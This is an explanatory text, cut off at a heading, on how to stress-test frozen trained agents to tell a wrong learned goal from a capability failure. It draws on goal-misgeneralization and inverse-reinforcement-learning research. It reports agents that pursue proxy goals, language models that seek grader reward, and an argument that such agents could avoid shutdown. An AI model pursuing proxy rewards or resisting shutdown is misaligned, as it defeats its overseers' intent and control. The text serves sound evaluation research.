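# Choosing where to intervene when stress-testing trained agents

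## The five places where a tester can intervene

A trained agent is a program that has learned to carry out a task one action at a time, such as a game-playing program, a robot controller or a language model that operates software. Testers usually run an agent under conditions like those of its training and record the score. However, an agent can earn a high score in several ways, and the differences between them show only when conditions change. Stress-testing means changing the conditions on purpose and watching what the agent does. The tester normally works with a frozen policy and doesn't alter the agent itself. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action, and it is frozen when its weights no longer change.

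### The loop between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. The agent interacts with its environment in a loop. At each step, it observes its situation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The standard description of this loop is the Markov decision process, and a small maze can show its parts.

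The maze has the shape of a T. A mouse starts at the foot of the stem. The crossbar runs along the top, and a piece of cheese lies at its right-hand end, in the upper right corner. (The example simplifies an experiment with larger mazes that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran to study agents that learn the wrong goal; they took the idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.) The process then consists of:

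- states: where the mouse is, where the cheese is and how the walls run;
- actions: up, down, left and right;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward, here 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise;
- a starting distribution $p(s_0)$, which during training always puts the mouse at the foot and the cheese in the upper right corner.

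"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the cheese vanished after twenty steps, the step count would have to be part of the state.

Most agents do not receive the whole state. The mouse, for example, receives a picture $x$ of the maze, and the observation function $O(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of that picture when the state is $s$.

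Under the rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, even a robot's own sensors, its motors and the computation of its reward. A tester who smears a robot's camera lens therefore changes the environment and leaves the agent unchanged.

There are five intervention points in this loop, and the maze offers an example of each:

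- Starting conditions: the cheese begins the episode in the upper left corner.
- Mid-episode state: the mouse has already turned into the right arm when the tester moves the cheese to the left end.
- Observations: the walls turn green in the mouse's picture, while the maze stays the same.
- Dynamics: the floor becomes slippery, and one move in five takes the mouse the opposite way.
- Reward: the tester pays 1 for reaching the upper left corner and nothing for the cheese.

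Other papers divide the loop differently. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts test environments by whether the starting state, the dynamics, the observations or the reward varies. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent's action as a separate place to intervene, for cases where something alters the action before it takes effect. Such a fault changes how the world responds to the action the policy chose, so it can go under dynamics. The behaviour of a cat, if one were added to the maze, could go there too.

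### Walking to the wrong place and getting stuck

Suppose the cheese starts in the upper left corner and the mouse scores zero for failing to reach it. The mouse may have climbed the stem, turned right and walked straight to the empty upper right corner, or it may have stopped at the junction and pushed against the wall until time ran out.

Langosco and colleagues classify the walk to the empty corner as goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Getting stuck would instead be a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise does not apply the term to agents that break or act at random.

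The mouse's walk to the corner shows that lack of skill does not explain why it missed the cheese. To get there, it had to tell walls from passages and choose moves that brought it nearer, and the same skills would have taken it to the cheese. Shah and colleagues include this condition in their definition, which requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The remaining explanation is that training tied the mouse's skills to a proxy goal, the corner, which coincided with the cheese until the tester separated the two.

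We can't draw that inference from a mouse that gets stuck. A mouse that seeks cheese could get stuck at the junction because an unfamiliar picture confuses it, but so could a mouse that seeks the corner or one with no real goal. If all three are about equally likely to get stuck, seeing it happen doesn't help us tell them apart. One exception is a mouse that repeatedly gets stuck halfway along the right arm when the cheese is on the left, because its position at least shows which way it was heading.

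*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent in which capability failures and goal failures are easy to tell apart, because it plans with separate learned models of the world and of reward. Errors in the world model make the agent run into walls, while errors in the reward model lead it to plan soundly for reaching the wrong place. In the second case, a better world model would only get it there more efficiently. Many agents are a single network without these separate parts, and Langosco and colleagues say only that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward. They also think goal failures are more dangerous, since a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one merely has accidents.

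Saying that an agent has a "goal" here is a claim about its behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require the agent to represent its goal internally, and they allow that several goals may fit the same behaviour. A single walk to the upper right corner could also come from a habit of pressing "up" until a wall stops the mouse and then pressing "right". The habit and the goal produce the same path in the T-shaped maze, but a maze with a winding route to the corner would distinguish them. A tester therefore looks for a goal-relevant disposition, meaning a stable tendency to bring about a certain outcome across changed circumstances. Formal tests can check whether a goal explains an agent's paths better than an aimless rule does.

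### A frozen policy is a fixed map

If the mouse has no memory, its policy is a function from picture to action, or from picture to a fixed set of probabilities over actions. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy as a mapping that fully characterises the agent's behaviour. The probability of a whole episode is then a product:

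$$P = p(s_0)\prod_t O(x_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid x_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The mouse contributes one factor to the product, $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$, and no intervention changes it. New starting conditions replace $p$, altered observations replace $O$ and altered dynamics replace $T$. A mid-episode edit overwrites one state, and the episode continues from there. These changes can affect the mouse's behaviour only by changing which pictures it sees and how often it sees them. The reward does not appear in the product, so changing it does not affect the mouse's behaviour.

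Changed dynamics cannot alter how the mouse responds to a given picture. At the junction of the slippery maze, it chooses "right" exactly as often as it did on a firm floor. It may then slip into the left arm, which it never entered in training, and anything odd it does there is a response to an unfamiliar picture. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics act on the next state directly.

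The fixed map can also mislead an observer. If the crossbar secretly reverses left and right while the cheese stays in its usual place, the best move at the junction becomes "left". But the mouse sees the same picture as before, so it chooses "right" and slides left. If it keeps choosing "right", it ends up at the far left end. Someone who saw only the path might conclude that the mouse likes the upper left corner, when in fact it didn't know that the controls were reversed.

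Changing the reward does not change the behavior of a frozen, memoryless mouse. Schott and colleagues exclude reward changes from their account of robustness because the reward function is used only in training. The essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* makes the more general point that training uses reward to select a network's parameters and never gives the reward to the network. If the tester moves the reward to the upper left corner, the mouse takes the same paths but its scores change, so the tester could get the same scores by rescoring old recordings.

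Nobody can show an agent every possible input, so a tester has to choose inputs carefully. Witty and colleagues offer a useful way to grade them. The agent reaches some states by following its own policy. It could reach others but does not, such as the left arm of the maze. A third group is valid but unreachable from the training start. For example, no sequence of moves puts the cheese in the upper left corner. A screen of random pixels is in none of these groups because it depicts no state of the maze, and Witty and colleagues would not expect an agent to cope with it.

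### Memory, continued learning and instructions

If the mouse has a memory, its input includes the history of pictures and actions so far as well as the latest picture. The map from inputs to actions is still fixed, but the same picture can now lead to different actions. In the reversed crossbar, a mouse that remembers pressing "right" and moving left has reason to press "left" next time. Changing the dynamics can therefore change what the mouse does at a given picture. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this ability to adapt within an episode as the benefit of policies that use their history. Changing the reward can also matter if the agent observes it. Shah and colleagues discuss an agent whose observations include its past reward.

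Some agents carry a record from one episode to the next. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that use such a record to improve at a new task without changing their weights. For a language model, *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C_t)$, where $q$ describes the task and $C_t$ contains the earlier attempts and their rewards. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, but the effective policy changes with $C_t$. As *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) observes, any adjustment must then come from the network's processing of the new context. A tester who does not clear the record between episodes will be testing a different effective policy in the tenth episode than in the first.

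An agent that keeps learning is harder to test because its policy changes. In Gu and colleagues' scheme, the agent receives the altered reward and updates its policy on it. A mouse that kept learning after the reward moved might well start visiting the upper left corner. That would show what it can learn but reveal little about what it was pursuing before. Earlier test results also go out of date, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that audits will probably need repeating after every update.

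Written instructions can make information about reward part of an agent's input. For example, a sign over the maze might say which corner is rewarded. The tester can then change the sign and the reward separately, but only changing the sign can affect a frozen mouse that never sees its reward. This distinction matters for language models that hold beliefs about how people score them. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. To test a frozen model for this, the tester has to change what it reads or believes about the grader, because changing the grader without the model's knowledge has no effect on its behavior.

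### Why the labels overlap

The five points are convenient labels, and many changes fit more than one. For example, a tester can make the floor slippery by writing "friction: low" into the starting state, holding it constant for the episode and using a single transition rule that depends on it. The mouse's experience is the same, but a change of dynamics has become a change of starting conditions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* generalises this with the contextual Markov decision process, in which each state is a pair $(s, c)$ and the context $c$ cannot change within an episode. The context may govern the dynamics, the observations and the reward as well as the start. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a gridworld example in which the agent can see the whole task, so the first state of an episode determines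 where the agent starts, where the goal is and where the doorways are.

The same physical quantity can be assigned to different places. In a robot example in *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), the mass of the load is context, while the friction of the terrain is a hidden part of the state. According to Schott and colleagues, disturbing the state, the action or the next state amounts to altering the transition rule. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) adds that changing the reward also changes the transition once the reward value is included in the state.

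A better question is how a change affects the best action under each candidate goal. The table compares two candidate goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the upper right corner. Unless otherwise noted, the cheese is in its usual place and the mouse is at the junction.

| Change to the maze | Usual label | Best move for the cheese | Best move for the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese starts at the left end | Starting conditions | Left | Right |
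| Mouse starts near the left end | Starting conditions | Right | Right |
| Tester moves the cheese to the left end once the mouse is in the right arm | Mid-episode state | Left | Right |
| Cheese slides to the left end by itself once the mouse is in the right arm | Dynamics | Left | Right |
| Crossbar reverses left and right | Dynamics | Left | Left |
| Walls look green | Observations | Right | Right |
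| Payment moves to the upper left corner | Reward | Right | Right |

The mouse sees the same pictures in the two rows where the cheese moves partway through, even though those rows have different labels. The two rows about starting conditions share a label, but only one is a distinguishing situation, where the candidate goals call for different actions. When the goals call for the same action, a wrong move is evidence against both. The more likely explanations are then a breakdown or, as in the reversed crossbar, missing information, but the mouse could also have a goal that nobody had listed. For example, if the mouse were heading for the nearer end of the crossbar, starting it near the left end would reveal this, but its training runs would not, because the two ends are equally far from the junction.

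## How an intervention can separate a wrong goal from a breakdown

The table above compares two goals that the tester named in advance. A trained agent's past behaviour usually fits many more, and a new test is informative only if it rules some of them out. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, has exact results on how far a change of environment can narrow the set of possible goals. But those results assume that the agent acts well in every environment, and a frozen network may break down in a new one. A tester therefore needs a situation in which the possible goals would lead to different behaviour, and evidence that the agent was still competent there.

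### Many rewards fit one policy

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an experimenter who watches an agent and wants to know $R(s)$, the reward it gets for arriving at each state $s$. The experimenter knows the states, actions and dynamics of the environment $E$, as well as its discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The experimenter also sees the agent's whole policy $\pi$ and assumes it is optimal in $E$.

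Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already shown in 2000 which rewards are consistent with such an observation. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same matrix when the agent follows its policy. The vector $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ then lists the value of every state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

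$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

From any state, following the policy for one step must lead to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. Amin and Singh write $K(E,\pi)$ for the set of rewards that meet this condition and stay within a fixed minimum and maximum.

One observation can establish little, as a corridor with two squares shows. The agent can stay where it is or cross to the other square, and it crosses from left to right and then stays on the right. The inequalities reduce to $R(\text{right}) \ge R(\text{left})$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, half of all possible pairs satisfy this, including a large reward on the right with none on the left, two nearly equal rewards, and no reward on either square.

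Amin and Singh separate two sources of this ambiguity. The first, which they call representational unidentifiability, arises because adding the same constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same incentives in different units, so treating them as one loses nothing. They also include the constant reward here. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so the constant reward belongs to $K(E,\pi)$ whatever the agent does, and no number of experiments of this kind can show that an agent has a goal at all.

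Experimental unidentifiability is the kind that a tester can reduce. It arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the tester has tried. In one of Amin and Singh's gridworlds, an agent takes a shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. The policy they drew fits a reward at $x$ alone, but it also fits an additional, smaller reward at a second square $y$, which would make the agent pass through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allowed it. Moving the walls can create a gridworld where the agent would take different paths under the two explanations.

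Training leaves the same kind of ambiguity. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the rewards under which the trained agent's action was the best one in every state it visited during training. Rewards for unvisited states can take any value that keeps those actions optimal. In CoinRun, a platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the set contains rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to argue that most goals in the set would lead an agent to avoid shutdown in a new situation. That conclusion needs strong assumptions, including that training picks a goal from the set at random and that the new situation never leads back to a familiar state.

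### Choosing environments that shrink the set

Each new environment gives a set of rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour there, and only rewards in every set remain candidates. After two experiments, the remaining candidates are $K(E,\pi)\cap K(E',\pi')$. A distinguishing situation for two goals is an environment in which no policy is optimal for both. If the agent is optimal there, its behaviour rules out at least one of them.

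The squares $x$ and $y$ allow a numerical example. Let the discount factor be 0.8, put the two squares at the ends of separate corridors, give no reward anywhere else, and let the agent stay at whichever square it reaches. Each step of distance then multiplies the worth of a square by 0.8. In the first maze $y$ is 4 steps away and $x$ is 11, and the agent goes to $y$. Therefore

$$0.8^{4}R(y) \ge 0.8^{11}R(x), \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{R(y)}{R(x)} \ge 0.8^{7} \approx 0.21.$$

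In the second maze, $x$ is one step closer, at 10 steps, and the agent goes to $x$. The same calculation gives $R(y)/R(x) \le 0.8^{6} \approx 0.26$. Combined with the result from the first maze, this means the reward at $y$ is between 21% and 26% of the reward at $x$. Most other mazes would have been less useful. For instance, if the agent had gone to $x$ with $x$ at 5 steps and $y$ at 4, we would have learned only that the ratio is at most 0.8.

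To work out how many environments it takes to identify every reward, Amin and Singh first give the experimenter complete control over the dynamics, including the power to make an action carry the agent from any state to any other. In the first of the procedure's two stages, the experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent, from either state in a pair, can stay or jump to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it values at least as highly as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and about $\log_2 d$ experiments find the best of $d$ states. A similar search finds the worst state.

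The second stage compares every other state with the best and worst states. In state $s$, the agent can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If it gambles, it remains wherever it lands. Choosing the gamble shows that $s$ is worth no more than the gamble, and staying shows that it is worth no less. The experimenter then adjusts $\alpha$ and repeats the test for all states in parallel, each time halving the range in which each state's reward could lie. With rewards scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the whole procedure finds every reward to within $\epsilon$ using on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, it needs about twenty.

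Real testers can't make a mouse jump across a maze, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a fixed menu of environments and a limited budget. For each environment, their greedy rule calculates the smallest reduction in the set of surviving rewards that the agent's behaviour could produce, then selects the environment where this minimum is largest. An environment never removes more from a set that earlier experiments have reduced than it would have removed from the full set. Because of these diminishing returns, the greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to guarantee nearly the same reduction.

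Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on grids of 10 by 10 squares in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square, chosen at random, had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter had to work out which squares had rewards and how large those rewards were relative to each other. Amin and Singh scored each method by its largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the error was above 5 for every one of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. An error near 1 is large enough to confuse a square worth 1 with a square worth nothing.

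In these runs the experimenter saw what the agent would do in every square. Someone who watches only a few episodes sees the agent's choices only along the paths it took, so the surviving set contains every reward for which some optimal policy agrees with those paths. Amin and Singh also ran this version, which is closer to what most testers of neural networks face.

### When the agent is not optimal

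All of this depends on the agent behaving optimally in every environment the experimenter presents. A frozen network may not do so, because its fixed mapping from inputs to actions isn't guaranteed to produce good actions in mazes unlike those it was trained on.

The inequalities have no term for incompetence, so a tester who relies on them will interpret mistakes as preferences. A mouse that gets stuck at the junction, for example, is behaving optimally if the reward is for standing there. The reversed crossbar leads to a worse error. The mouse's path on the normal floor implies that the right end is worth at least as much as the left, and its path on the reversed floor implies the opposite, so an experimenter who intersects the two sets of possible rewards will conclude that the mouse values both ends equally. When a series of experiments leaves only constant rewards, a tester should suspect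 that the agent is making mistakes before concluding that it is indifferent.

The comparison between goals still holds because it doesn't depend on the agent. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for when two goals have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that training includes. A tester can check for this without running any network by computing the best actions for each goal, as in the table for the T-shaped maze. The same calculation shows which changed conditions would end the ambiguity.

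Friedl and colleagues also prove that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal once conditions change. The proof assumes that the training method might produce any agent that is fully capable under the training conditions, and that the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that leads to very poor results elsewhere. It does not show how likely this outcome is. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if, under the new conditions, the agent acts optimally for some other goal while doing very badly at the intended one. Few networks act optimally for any goal, so in practice a tester has to accept behaviour that comes close.

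Other work examines how much a tester can infer about the reward when the agent's choices are partly random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, behaviour in one environment identifies them only up to "shaping", however much data there is. Shaping adds $\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state, $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is the discount factor. Over time the added terms cancel in expectation, leaving only the value of $\Phi$ at the starting state, so the agent's best policy stays the same. But the expectation depends on where actions lead, so if the tester changes the dynamics, terms that used to cancel generally no longer do.

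*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a check that a tester can run before collecting any data. It assumes experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, so they choose better actions more often. Two experts share the same reward but act in separate environments, with dynamics $T^1$ and $T^2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The tester stacks the blocks $(I-\gamma_1T^1_a \;\; I-\gamma_2T^2_a)$, one for each action $a$, into a single matrix. With $|S|$ states, the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. A small difference between the environments can be enough. In a gridworld with 100 squares, the condition held when 40% of moves went to a random neighbouring square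 in one environment and 20% did in the other.

Some rewards can't be identified however many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes something that evolves entirely on its own, such as the wind. An agent can't influence the wind, so a liking for windy days wouldn't show in its behaviour. This matters less if the tester only wants to predict what the agent will do, which is usually the aim. In a windy gridworld, Rolland and colleagues recovered a reward from four experts who had faced different wind patterns. The reward wasn't the true one, but it led to the right policy under a pattern new to all four. More generally, they show that two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would narrow down the reward no further.

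*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) models an expert that can make mistakes. The probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(c\,Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The expert almost always picks the best action when $c$ is large and often errs when $c$ is small, though worse errors remain rarer. In one example, the expert walks to the nearest goal in a maze with lava and three goal squares. Watching it repeatedly in the same maze would reveal only that goal, but watching it in a few well-chosen mazes revealed all three goals and most of the lava.

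In the most recent of these studies, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through all the available dynamics, then ask for demonstrations wherever the current estimate of the reward is least certain in ways that affect behaviour. Their method learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods required. If the expert is not optimal as the method assumes, the guarantees still hold, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short. The guarantees are therefore still useful for a slightly clumsy agent, but for a network that breaks down in the new environment, the additional error may be so large that they are worthless.

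All of these experts respond to their environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in a changing environment, provided that it adapts to the changes. A frozen policy may not adapt, and its mistakes are often systematic, so averaging over more episodes will not remove them.

Even so, frozen networks can be surprisingly orderly outside their training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents, in one or two stages, to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. They then tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of objects, recording how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. To see whether the choices formed a consistent order, they fitted a single score to each object, so that the difference between two scores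 gave the probability of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently. A tester can look for this kind of regularity when it is unreasonable to expect optimal behaviour.

Researchers sometimes don't check whether an agent is still competent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a 2026 work on policies that are readable decision trees, presents a case study in detecting goal misgeneralization. Training always put the goal in the top right corner and the lava in the same place, and when either moved, the agent got stuck. Showing that it had learned the wrong goal would have required runs in which it navigated to the old corner.

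### Comparing an agent with a device

Langosco and colleagues make the competence check formal with a method that Laurent Orseau and two co-authors had proposed in 2018. It sets two explanations of a path against each other. Under the first, the path comes from an "agent", a system that is trying to reach some goal. Under the second, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that responds to its immediate input and aims at nothing. Write $\tau$ for the path, $R$ for a possible goal (expressed as a reward) and $d$ for a possible device. Each explanation is an average over its candidates, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand:

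$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths there. Unlike Amin and Singh's method, this comparison can favour the view that the policy has no goal.

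Suppose a tester lists 100 squares as possible goals and 100 habits as possible devices, all equally plausible within their lists. The mouse takes ten steps to the upper right corner, and a mouse heading for that corner would make each of those moves with probability 0.9. The corner alone then contributes $0.9^{10}/100$, or about 0.0035, to $p_{\text{agt}}$. In the T-shaped maze, the habit of pressing "up" and then "right" may predict the route equally well. It then contributes the same amount to $p_{\text{dev}}$, and the result favors neither explanation. If the route winds instead, and no habit on the list predicts it better than picking one of four moves at random, $p_{\text{dev}}$ falls to $0.25^{10}$, about one in a million, and the goal explains the path more than 3,600 times better.

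Langosco and colleagues computed the two averages for four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The first led from a random start to the goal's usual square. The second also led there, but the goal was elsewhere. The third imitated an agent that had memorised a single route. It wandered at random for 50 steps unless it came across the route, which it then followed to the end. The fourth led to the goal wherever it was. The table gives the results. Its middle columns hold negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

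| Kind of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust success | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the wandering path looks more like a device than an agent, at odds of about 14 to 1. The test doesn't separate the misgeneralizing path from the robust one, and it shouldn't, because both head toward a goal. The reward separates those two, and the tester can then ask which goal best explains the misgeneralizing path. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal $R$ given the path $\tau$ is proportional to $p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

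Langosco and colleagues generated the four kinds of path with scripts written to match each description, not with trained networks. The results therefore confirm that the formula sorts clear cases correctly, but they don't show how it would handle a network that has only partly broken down. The verdict also depends on which goals and devices are on the two lists. In the gridworld, a goal-seeking agent could use its position, whereas a device could use only the type of square ahead in the direction of its last move. A tester who allowed richer devices could explain more paths without a goal, although each device would get less weight because the prior would be spread over more of them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments.

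### Controls for an ordinary test

Most testers will not compute these averages, but they can approximate the comparison with a few extra measurements. The first is to score the proxy goal as well as the intended one. If the mouse rarely reaches the cheese, the tester needs to know how often it reaches the corner and how often it reaches neither. Brown and Young's three-way record does this for pairs of objects. Langosco and colleagues likewise separated CoinRun runs in which the agent died or got stuck from those in which it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. The tester should choose the proxy before looking at the results, because almost any wandering path ends somewhere that could be called a goal afterwards. The tester can also check whether the agent was pursuing the proxy or reached it as a by-product, for example by guaranteeing the proxy in advance and seeing whether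 the agent still works for it.

Accidents can inflate either score. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 30 of 100 mazes, and the route to the corner crosses the cheese in 28 of the 100. A mouse that headed for the corner and ignored the cheese would still reach it 28 times. A difference of 2 is well within chance, so the score is little evidence of even a partial interest in cheese. Langosco and colleagues obtained such a base rate for CoinRun by working out how often an agent would run into the coin if it couldn't see the coin. In a maze test with two objects to choose between, they excluded cases where the agent had to pass through one to reach the other. The proxy score needs a base rate too, because a mouse that moves at random in a small maze will sometimes end up in the corner.

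The task must also remain solvable. If a wall seals off the cheese, even a mouse that wants the cheese may go to the corner because it can't reach it. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin only where the agent could reach it. In a gridworld, the tester can check solvability with a shortest-path search. In a more complex environment, a person or a separately trained agent can attempt the task. When a program chooses the test environments, this check can be part of its objective. Kleine Buening and colleagues select the environment in which a policy based on the current guess about the reward would lose the most compared with an agent that knew the reward. An unsolvable environment scores close to zero on that measure because the informed agent would do no better. A program that searched only for environments where the tested agent does poorly could return unsolvable ones.

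A fourth run takes little effort and is often worth adding. In it, the tester makes a change that is just as unfamiliar but keeps the goals in agreement, such as moving the cheese halfway along the right arm, so that reaching either the cheese or the corner requires a right turn at the junction. If the mouse gets lost there, it is probably reacting to the strange picture, and its failure when the cheese is on the left is then weak evidence about its goal. If it turns right without trouble, unfamiliarity becomes a weaker explanation for that failure.

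### What behaviour cannot settle

Amin and Singh's experimenter knows how the environment works, assumes that the agent knows it too, and is uncertain only about the reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead consider an observer who knows what the agent is trying to achieve but not what it believes about the world. They assume that the agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. They then ask what the agent will do after an intervention that fixes some variable at a given value.

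Their first theorem gives an exact condition for ruling a decision out. The agent will not choose decision B if, under the intervention, the worst result that the training data allow for some decision A is better than the best result they allow for B. If no pair of decisions meets this condition, the observer can rule out nothing. For any decision, there will be two internal models that fit all the training data equally well, one that makes it the best choice and one that makes it a bad choice.

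Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients in the training data have a blood-pressure value labelled 1. For these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system will now be used on patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1, so treatment 1 seems the obvious choice.

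But the data don't show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of them and treatment 0 works for all of them. Treatment 1 then succeeds in 40% of patients and treatment 0 in 80% (20% plus 60%), so the advantage of treatment 1 is −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the other 60% respond only to treatment 1. Treatment 1 then succeeds for everyone and treatment 0 for 20%, so the advantage of treatment 0 is −0.8. Since neither lower bound is above zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. A system whose model matches the first case would prescribe treatment 0, and nothing in its behaviour during training would have indicated this.

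The size of the gap depends on how familiar the new condition is. If the same pattern held but more than two thirds of the training patients had blood pressure 1, the worst case for treatment 1 would beat the best case for treatment 0, and the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that data from several environments, in which experimenters have already fixed some of the variables, also tighten the bounds. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the nature of the change is unspecified, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

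Uncertainty about the goal weakens the bounds. If the medical system is pursuing a proxy for the patient's health, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the bounds drop to −1, the lowest possible value. If instead the proxy registers success at least 90% of the time when a patient does well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82, which are looser than before but still informative.

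An agent that acts competently on its goal and beliefs can therefore still act wrongly after an intervention, either because its goal is wrong or because it has a wrong belief about what the intervention did. The mouse on the reversed floor is an example of a wrong belief. The case for a wrong goal is stronger when the agent can see what has changed and has met the separate parts of the new situation before. If a mouse passes the cheese on its way to the corner, that is better evidence of a wrong goal when the mouse trained in mazes with many layouts and often walked both left and right than when it has never seen a left arm.

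## Changing the starting conditions

The simplest way to create a distinguishing situation is to edit the environment before the agent takes its first step. A tester can redraw the walls, move an object, change the number of objects or start the agent somewhere else, and the episode then runs by its usual rules. These edits can't conflict with anything the agent has already seen or done, unlike edits to a game in progress, such as those Witty and colleagues made in the arcade game Amidar. They also take little work, because many of the games researchers use build their levels with a program, and a small change to that program produces thousands of edited levels.

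### Moving the goal and moving the agent

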